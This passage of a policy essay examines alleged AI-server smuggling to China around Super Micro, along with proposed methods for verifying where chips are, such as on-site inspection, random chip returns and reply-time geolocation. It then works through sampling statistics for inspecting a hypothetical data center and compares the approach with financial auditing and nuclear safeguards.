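Super Micro delivered the servers in batches of 2, 64 and 64, starting in January 2026. The first 66 went to China, 16 directly and 50 through Indonesia. Eight from the last batch also went to China, through Japan and Hong Kong. Prosecutors put the profit on those 74 at about $21.2 million. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan by asking for an export permit, and forged papers in the application led to the group's discovery.

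At a hearing in November, a project manager from Chief Telecom, one of the accused, denied any crime. He said that his company was only a kind of landlord and that customers in the business often move servers, which is a fair description of colocation.

### Which checks would have exposed the deceptions

The table takes both sets of allegations as prosecutors state them.

| Alleged deception | Audit step it defeated | Ordinary check that would probably have exposed it |
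|---|---|---|
| Replicas in place of servers | The count | Opening a few cases chosen at random and switching the machines on |
| Serial-number stickers on replicas | Matching items to the purchase record | Comparing the sticker with the number stored in the running machine |
| A "friendly" auditor and an absent one | Independent observation | Auditors chosen by people with no stake in the sale, working in pairs |
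| False leases, or a quotation used as a lease | Inspection of documents | Confirmation from the landlord, and a comparison of the order with the racks and power on site |
| A broker posing as a law firm's assistant | Questions to the buyer's representatives | A call to the law firm |
| A distributor that paid for Flying Tiger's order in advance | Review of the buyer's finances | Tracing where the money came from |
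| Resale after an approved site visit | The site visit | A second visit after delivery, with a list of serial numbers |

If the August count included every server in the warehouse, it had no sampling risk. Counting them all again would have given the same answer, as it would have for an auditor counting MiniScribe's cartons. Switching on one replica would have been more useful than counting the other 2,106. A warehouse may lack the power to run an AI server, in which case the inspector would have to take a few to a data center.

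It was also odd that the servers were boxed up in a warehouse. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a buyer with thousands of them should have to explain why it isn't using them. The false leases may have been meant to explain this. A landlord could have exposed the leases, as the building's owner could have exposed the fraud at ZZZZ Best, but only if the auditor found the landlord's address independently. In Taiwan even that might have failed, because a letter to Chief Telecom could have reached the project manager whom prosecutors now accuse. A letter to its finance department would have been safer.

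The smugglers took a risk by using the same replicas twice. If the August auditors had put numbered seals on the machines they counted and given the Commerce Department their list, the smugglers would have struggled to explain a replica with a new serial number and an old seal. They would also have had to explain a missing seal.

The Taiwanese visit could establish only whether the site had room for the servers, and it should have shown that it didn't. Comparing the order with the room required only the ability to read a floor plan and a power rating. Counting the first 66 servers before releasing the last 64 would have given another chance to stop the scheme.

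Prosecutors say that in both cases, people at the seller helped the buyer pass the seller's own review. Salespeople earn money when a shipment goes out, and Zaobao reports that the two Super Micro employees in Taiwan received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. More thorough inspections would help less if a sales manager still relayed the results to headquarters.

### Avellar and Grunewald's methods

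*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the fullest response to these cases so far. It describes ten methods that the US government could put in place within about a year, including six for checking where chips are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published it as a report in August 2026, and it came out again as a paper in September.

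| Method | Effectiveness | Access it requires | Weaknesses they concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, staged equipment, forged serial numbers |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staging, computer-generated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staging, and video data that can still be faked |
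| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas, swapped serial numbers, the need for a chip registry and trained staff |
| Location from reply times | High | Not invasive | No view of chips in transit or storage, manipulated delays |

A method rated "high" is difficult to evade for a state-backed buyer, a company hiding behind shell firms, or a broker set up to supply barred customers. A sophisticated opponent could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method used on its own. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings are their own judgement and do not come from testing.

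The rating for on-site inspection seems too high given that prosecutors allege replica servers passed an inspection in August 2025. It is easier to defend for the inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe. The company sends its inventory list, rack map and shipping records beforehand, along with the names and credentials of the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, test whether the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and compare the people present with the names they were given. Nearly every step counters a specific tactic alleged in the Super Micro case, though a new tactic might still succeed.

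For on-site inspections, they mention attestation only in a footnote, as a stronger but slower check. Inspectors would check serial numbers first, then use attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. This order makes sense if inspectors choose the chips for attestation at random from those whose serial numbers match. If they used attestation only on chips with suspicious labels, they would never test a well-labelled replica.

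An inspector also needs a list to sample from, and the Commerce Department often lacks a good one. Its licence applications and export filings show what was shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer holds now, and most buyers, unlike Validated End Users, don't have to keep an inventory log. Even so, an inspector who knows roughly how many chips should be at a site can tell when the building is too small for them. The records should also improve somewhat under a new licence requirement. According to EconoTimes, the department announced on 16 November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

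### Asking for a chip back

In a random return request, the inspector picks a serial number from a registry and the operator has to send in that chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship it by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

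This is a book-to-floor test in which the operator sends the chip to the inspector. The operator can't prepare a room, choose an auditor or send an impostor to answer questions. It can still send a replica or another chip labeled with the right number, so the embassy would need staff who can tell the difference and preferably equipment to power up the chip and verify its identity.

Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Two days might be enough to fly one back from a neighbouring country and hand it to a local carrier, but the smuggler would first have to get that particular chip back from a customer who had paid for it. A smuggler could plausibly do that once, but it seems much less likely for dozens of chips drawn at random.

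Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work that data centers already do. They cite a study of 1,056 accelerators in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The argument is stronger for large operators. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and 60 return requests would add 13 percent to that work. An operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45, so the same 60 requests would more than double the work. They also propose that the government lend operators chips from a reserve during the check, which would reduce the lost computing time but not the handling.

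### Video and reply times

The two video methods differ in who controls the camera. In one, fixed cameras watch the servers. Each camera is in view of at least one other and holds a cryptographic certificate that shows which device recorded the footage. In the other, an employee carries the camera, as in a remote stock count, and the auditor can ask the employee to hold up a code, go to a particular rack or open a server.

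Most of the safeguards are meant to stop an operator from sending recorded or computer-generated footage. They would have done little against the alleged deception of August 2025, because live video of a replica looks much like live video of a server. Only the instruction to open a machine or switch it on addresses that problem. Fixed cameras can record the preparations for an inspection, which an inspector who arrives the next day, in person or by video, doesn't see. The most damaging pictures the Justice Department has released in the Super Micro case show such preparations.

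The last of the six methods uses attestation to estimate where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Ordinary internet routes are slower and less direct, so the true distance is usually much shorter. A system could correct for this to narrow the estimate, but an operator with an unusually fast private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. An operator can also add delay to make the result less precise, and someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. To address these weaknesses, Avellar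 and Grunewald propose placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry that ties each chip to a place.

The estimated cost is less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have tried a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed it is working on the technology.

Timing a chip's replies does not work while the chip is in a box, and Company-1's servers were supposedly in boxes. But inspectors could keep track of which chips have not replied, and move any that have not done so within, say, three months of delivery to the top of the list for a visit or a return request. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar layered arrangement, in which reply times provide continuous monitoring, video provides periodic support, and inspectors visit the riskiest sites and those with anomalies.

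The other four methods concern who the customers are and what they do with the chips. Stricter background checks on buyers, and audits of whether exporters made those checks, both rate "medium" and "not invasive". These checks and audits might have uncovered Flying Tiger's finances. They would be weaker in a case like Super Micro's, where prosecutors allege that senior people at the exporter helped prepare the false records.

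### Accredited export auditors

The Commerce Department's export agency has a small budget and old technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would not be enough even if Congress agreed. They therefore want the agency to accredit independent private auditors to do much of the checking. These auditors could inspect sites, direct video walkthroughs, trace documents and draw the serial numbers for return requests. No such system exists yet, but a separate report from the same institute sets out the proposal in detail.

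The plan copies financial auditing and would raise the same question of who picks and pays the auditor. An exporter that could choose among accredited firms would have reason to prefer a lenient one, and the "friendly" auditor in the indictment is an extreme case of this problem. The agency could assign auditors itself and charge exporters a fee. It could also repeat some inspections unannounced and withdraw accreditation from firms whose results the repeat inspections contradict.

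Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on material that the exporter or the chip's owner provides and could falsify. They argue for using several methods at once because each makes smuggling more expensive and difficult. This is reasonable as long as the methods do not all rely on the same false record. The replicas, for example, would have passed a document check, a serial-number check and a video check of the serial numbers.

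### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed in early December to keep the act in the final text. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

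The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. How much the Act would change depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which permits "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Other permitted mechanisms include location signals from the chip and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), attestations by the company, meaning written statements rather than cryptographic proof.

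Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. This is a good objection, because prosecutors date the relabelling of the replicas to the day before the Commerce Department's visit, and the relabelling could not have been timed that way without notice. But surprise would not be enough if the replicas were already labelled and in place. An audit like the one in August 2025 would fit the words "on-site audits or inventories", so the department would have to specify by regulation that inspectors switch machines on and check their identities.

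In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, disputed whether the more demanding option is possible, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Nvidia's public work on location software makes his account believable.

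The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with that deadline unchanged, the department would have until December 2027.

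## An audit-style inspection of a declared data center, with numbers

A law that requires "on-site audits or inventories" leaves open what inspectors should do on site. Auditing practice suggests most of the steps, and an example with an invented site shows how much they would probably catch. The detection rates in the example are calculated rather than measured in a trial.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 accelerators at one data center, in 1,250 servers of eight accelerators each. The building has 300 racks with five server positions each, or 1,500 positions in total. The operator says the 250 positions without accelerators hold storage and network equipment.

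### Fixing the list and logging movements

The inspectors need a list that the operator can no longer adjust. For example, the operator could file an updated list every Monday, and the inspectors could arrive without notice and use the last version filed before they arrived. Each accelerator has its own line, which gives its serial number, model, rack position and the serial number of its server.

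Some machines will have moved since Monday. On arrival, the inspectors copy the log of deliveries and removals and note the last ticket number for each, as auditors do at a cutoff. They then ask the operator to stop moving accelerators until the visit ends. This should disrupt the operator little, because at the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site of this size replaces about 45 accelerators a year, or less than one a week. If one fails during the visit, an inspector can watch the repair and record both serial numbers. Another inspector stays at the loading dock to check that the operator keeps to the freeze.

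### Drawing the serial numbers

The inspectors draw serial numbers from the list only after they arrive. The operator may suspect them of steering the draw towards machines that interest their intelligence service, and the inspectors' superiors may worry that one of them has been bribed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) deals with draws that do not depend on any one person's honesty. In a simple version, each side seals a random number in an envelope, the two sides open their envelopes together, and a public program uses both numbers to choose lines from the list. If one side chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, the other cannot predict the result.

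The number of lines to draw depends on how many missing accelerators the inspectors want to be able to detect. The table uses the formula for a finite record.

| Accelerators missing | Chance that 59 draws include one | Chance that 294 draws include one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 6% | 26% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 3% | 9,500 |

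Officials who check imported plants for pests use the same mathematics. Their international standard, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), warns that a pest-free sample does not mean that the whole shipment is pest-free. At the imaginary site, 59 clean draws are more likely than not even if 100 accelerators are missing.

Inspectors should draw individual accelerators at random from the whole list, even though checking complete racks would save walking. The plant-health standard calls the rack method cluster sampling and says that it works well when the pests are spread at random. A dishonest operator won't spread the gaps at random. Suppose it has taken 500 accelerators from 13 racks and left the server cases in place. Checking two of the 250 racks that should hold accelerators would cover 80 accelerators, which is more than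 59, but the chance of picking at least one of the 13 racks is only about 10 percent.

Once inspectors have opened a server to check one accelerator, they might as well check all eight. If the operator has removed one accelerator from each of 100 servers, checking all eight raises the chance of detection from 45 to about 99 percent. It doesn't raise the chance if the operator has removed whole servers.

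The inspectors may also want to check machines that seem suspicious, such as a rack with fresh labels. The plant-health standard allows targeted picks to find a problem, but does not allow any statistical conclusion from them. The inspectors should record these picks separately and leave them out when they calculate how many accelerators could be missing.

### From the list to the floor

For each line sampled from the list, the inspectors go to the rack position and look for the accelerator. If it isn't there, the operator has to say where it is. "Away for repair" is an acceptable answer only if the repair shop or courier confirms that the accelerator left before the inspectors arrived. An accelerator brought in later from another building counts as a discrepancy, even if it is genuine, because the list gave the wrong location.

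Shavit estimates that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day. At that rate, 59 checks would take one person 15 working days, or a team of five three days. The same team would need three weeks for 294 checks. Nuclear inspections at some sites already take more work than this. Baker cites a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which says that checking the inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors between 7 and 14 days.

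### From the floor to the list

For the floor-to-book test, the inspectors draw rack positions from the floor plan.

Suppose 75 of the 250 positions declared as storage and network equipment actually hold AI servers, with 600 unlisted accelerators in total. If the inspectors draw 59 positions from all 1,500, they have about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 75. If they draw only from the 250, nine positions are enough for a similar chance. The plant-health standard recommends this kind of division, called stratified sampling, when inspectors have some idea where the problem may be. Here they do, because putting an unlisted server in a listed server's position would leave the listed server missing, which the first test could detect.

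The inspectors have to open the server cases, because a server holding AI chips could be labelled as storage, and neither a look from the aisle nor a check of the label would reveal the chips. They should also search storerooms, workshops and crates, which a sample of rack positions would miss.

Electricity records are a weaker check on this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. Another 600 would add about 0.6 megawatts at full load. An operator could attribute that 6 percent difference to a warm week or a heavier workload.

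### Checking identity

The table above leaves out non-sampling risk. If the operator has replaced 500 accelerators with fakes, 59 draws will include at least one fake 95 percent of the time, but the inspectors may not recognise it.

Suppose their check recognises a fake only one time in five. Each draw then exposes a fake with probability 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, and the chance of exposing at least one is

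1 − 0.99^59 = 45 percent

This is the same chance as for 100 missing accelerators, because a fifth of 500 is 100. The inspectors would need about 300 draws to get back to 95 percent. If the fakes always pass, the inspectors will miss them even if they examine all 10,000.

Under the plant-health standard, inspectors should not assume that they will notice every pest in the items they inspect, and the standard gives 80 percent as an example detection rate. With a check that catches 80 percent of fakes, 59 draws expose a fake 91 percent of the time. The check that catches one fake in five would need about 240 draws to do as well. Twelve draws with a check that never fails give a 46 percent chance, slightly better than 59 draws with the weak check, so when the concern is fakes, identifying each item reliably can matter more than drawing more items.

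These figures again assume that the chance of spotting each fake is independent of the others. The one-in-five figure might instead mean that one inspection team in five knows how to spot this kind of fake and the other four never do. In that case, the chance of detection with 59 draws is about 19 percent, and no number of draws can raise it above 20 percent.

The inspectors could make the check much stronger in four steps:

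1. Disconnect the server from the site's network, so that a machine elsewhere can't answer for it.
2. Connect the inspectors' own laptop and ask each accelerator to sign a new random number.
3. Compare the signature and the serial number stored in the chip with the manufacturer's records.
4. Give the accelerator a timed computation that a weaker chip could not finish fast enough.

The signature check can also run over the network on all 10,000 accelerators at once. An operator that relayed the questions to chips in another country would pass this remote check for every accelerator, but would fail on any sampled machine once an inspector unplugged its network cable.

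An inspectorate can estimate its recognition rate by having two inspectors examine the same machines separately. Suppose the first flags 12 fakes, the second flags 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first inspector caught 6 of the 10 that the second found, which suggests a recognition rate of 60 percent. If 12 is 60 percent of the total, there are about 20 fakes, four of which neither inspector flagged. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows how to estimate both the defect rate and the inspectors' detection rates from their counts, without knowing which defects they both found.

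This works only if the two inspectors make independent mistakes. If a certain replica fools everyone, the estimate leaves it out. Planting known fakes at a cooperative site would be a better test for this.

### Reconciling the results

After the checks, the inspectors have to decide what the discrepancies mean. Suppose 56 of the 59 accelerators are in order. One of the other three has a serial number with two digits swapped on the list, but the chip's signature matches the manufacturer's record. Another is away for repair, and the courier confirms the date. The third is missing, and the operator can't explain why.

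If only the unexplained absence counts as a failure, attribute sampling gives an upper limit of 4.74/59, or about 800 accelerators across the site. If all three count, the limit is 7.75/59, or about 1,300. Each explanation the inspectors accept lowers the limit by hundreds of accelerators, so they should decide before the visit which explanations they will accept and what evidence each one needs.

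At the lower limit, with the same 5 percent risk, one failure in 59 draws is consistent with only about nine missing accelerators at the whole site. The inspectors can't tell from this sample whether they have found a clerical lapse or a large diversion, so they should look further. At this site, they could run the signature check on every accelerator and then visit each one that doesn't respond.

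They should also match the whole list against the manufacturer's sales and other operators' lists, which a computer can do in seconds without a sample.

Before leaving, the inspectors send their results and a copy of the movement log to their own office. The operator then corrects the list, and the next inspection starts from the corrected version.

### Weighting the draw by computing power

In the example so far, every accelerator counts equally. Many sites have a mix of stronger and weaker chips, and the stronger ones matter more under a rule about computing power. Inspectors can account for this by using monetary-unit sampling with units of declared computing power in place of dollars.

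Suppose the site has 8,000 standard accelerators, each worth one unit, and 2,000 newer ones, each worth three. The declared total is 14,000 units. With 60 draws, the sampling interval is 14,000/60, or about 233 units.

| | Standard | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators declared | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Units declared | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected draws if every accelerator is equally likely | 48 | 12 |
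| Expected draws if every unit is equally likely | 34 | 26 |

Now suppose the operator has sold 300 of the newer accelerators and put standard ones in their place under the old labels. These are 3 percent of the accelerators, so 60 equal draws include at least one of them 84 percent of the time. They account for 6.4 percent of the declared units, so weighted draws include at least one 98 percent of the time. But weighting makes missing standard accelerators harder to detect. If the operator has removed 300 of those instead, weighted draws include at least one of them only 73 percent of the time, against 84 percent for equal draws.

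A standard chip declared as a newer one still provides one of its three declared units, so its tainting is 67 percent. If the inspectors find one such chip in 60 draws, the Stringer bound on the overstatement is

233 × [3.00 + 0.67 × (4.74 − 3.00)] = about 970 units

A clean sample would have given 700 units, and a sample with one completely missing accelerator would have given about 1,100. The inspectors can compare these figures with a limit on how much computing power may be unaccounted for. They could not do this with a simple count of faulty machines.

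Studies of audited accounts give some support for the weighting. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that items with larger recorded values were more likely to contain errors. Nobody has shown that the same is true of more powerful chips, though their higher resale price gives an operator more reason to divert them.

The method is suited to finding accelerators that are absent or weaker than declared, which is the usual worry under export controls. Under a cap on computing power, the operator would instead want to declare strong chips as weak ones. A newer accelerator listed as standard has only a third of the chance of selection it should have, and its tainting is minus 200 percent, which the Stringer bound does not allow for. The weighted draw also cannot select an accelerator that is missing from the list.

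### Accelerators in other buildings

The floor-to-book test covers only rooms the inspectors may enter, so it would miss the 600 unlisted accelerators if the operator kept them in an off-site warehouse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about checks on how operators use their chips, which cover large, known sites even though a cheat is more likely to use small, secret ones.

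Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data center must be to escape detection by outsiders. A data center with about 10,000 H100s, the size of the imaginary site, needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. One with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They concede that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that an operator who deliberately disguises a site may hide a larger one. An operator could therefore hide 600 accelerators without much difficulty, at least from satellites.

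Sales records are more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The samples would come from the manufacturer's list, so they could include chips the operator never declared.

This check depends on knowing who bought the chips, but for many existing chips, nobody outside the trade knows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate in which Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times the number at the imaginary site.

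### Objections to the comparison with auditing

The company under audit pays the auditor. Official inspectors would avoid that conflict of interest, though they may face political pressure to find or overlook a violation. If governments relied on accredited private auditors instead, officials could recheck a random share of their reports. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* gives figures that apply here. If officials recheck a tenth of the reports, they have a better than 99 percent chance of selecting at least one false report from an auditor who has written fifty, but only a 10 percent chance if the auditor has written just one. Rechecking would therefore do much more to deter an auditor who regularly passes bad sites than one who takes a single large bribe.

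The next objection is that a state can deceive inspectors far better than a company can. MiniScribe used bricks and cardboard boxes, but Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They note that H100s contain a private key for proving identity but doubt that it is secure against the most capable states. If a state could extract the keys, it could load them into stand-ins that would pass every signature check.

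The inspectors would then need checks that do not depend on the key, such as the timed computation or a laboratory examination of a few chips. These are harder to organise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary site inspections are possible today, though labour-intensive. The paper also describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level is meant to detect active deception, partly by destroying sample chips to examine them. The researchers who devised the scale called its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

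Nuclear inspection provides some evidence that inspectors can succeed against states. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties, and no case in which a state had diverted a significant amount of material from a site under full IAEA inspection. States have also made the kind of mistake that auditors look for. Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

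This record is encouraging but thin. Baker knew of only a few serious attempts to cheat under the strongest systems, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record. Detection can also be slow. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles after Russia began developing the missile in question. A state may respond to good inspections at declared sites by cheating elsewhere.

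A third difficulty is that governments have no agreed materiality figure for chips, whereas auditors can work one out from a company's accounts. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four set a limit on computing power, and they would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. One can convert these limits into numbers of chips using the draft treaty's estimate that 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

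| Ban on training runs above | H100s that could reach it in a year | Draws for a 95% chance if that many are missing from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 31 | About 920 |
| 10^25 operations | 308 | 96 |
| 10^27 operations | About 31,000 | More than the site holds |

Real training runs use chips less efficiently than this, so they would need more chips. The same visit could require 96 checks or 920, depending on which proposal governments adopted. Under the loosest limit, this site alone could not break the rule, so inspectors would have to set one tolerance for all of an operator's sites together.

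Nuclear inspectors also lacked such a figure until governments gave them one. The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", which *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) explains as the amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make a bomb. The agency also sets deadlines for detection, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA sizes its samples to have a given probability of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to add up to a significant quantity. Governments could define a significant quantity of chips in the same way, but they would have to revise it as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

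Operators will also object that inspectors could learn their secrets. A data center may contain unreleased AI models, customers' data and details of how its machines are connected. Inspectors need little of this information, because they can read serial numbers, test the hardware and look inside cases without reading the models or the data. An operator could wipe a server or remove its storage drives before an inspector connects a laptop. The operator can also keep most of the list private by filing a sealed version of each line and revealing only the lines the inspectors select. The sealed version is a code that hides the line's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes the line.

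That protection would also keep the inspectors from searching the sealed list for duplicates or comparing it with the manufacturer's sales. A neutral body that both sides trusted might do both checks. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so governments have accepted greater exposure before. They did so when both feared nuclear war, and Baker expects governments to be less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI while they consider its risks less pressing.

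Finally, courts back up an audit, as they did in the Phar-Mor case. American export law has some reach abroad. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Commerce Department can fine foreign companies that resell controlled chips, but trials usually depend on extradition, and tracing the chips may require the foreign government's help. If that government operates the data center, there may be no court to go to. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty during its invasion of Ukraine, and the inspections did not resume.

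Control over the next shipment of accelerators is the best substitute for a court, but it works only while the operator depends on foreign chips. A country that makes its own chips, or already has enough, can refuse the inspection and lose little. Other governments would learn something from the refusal, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what those governments should do next.
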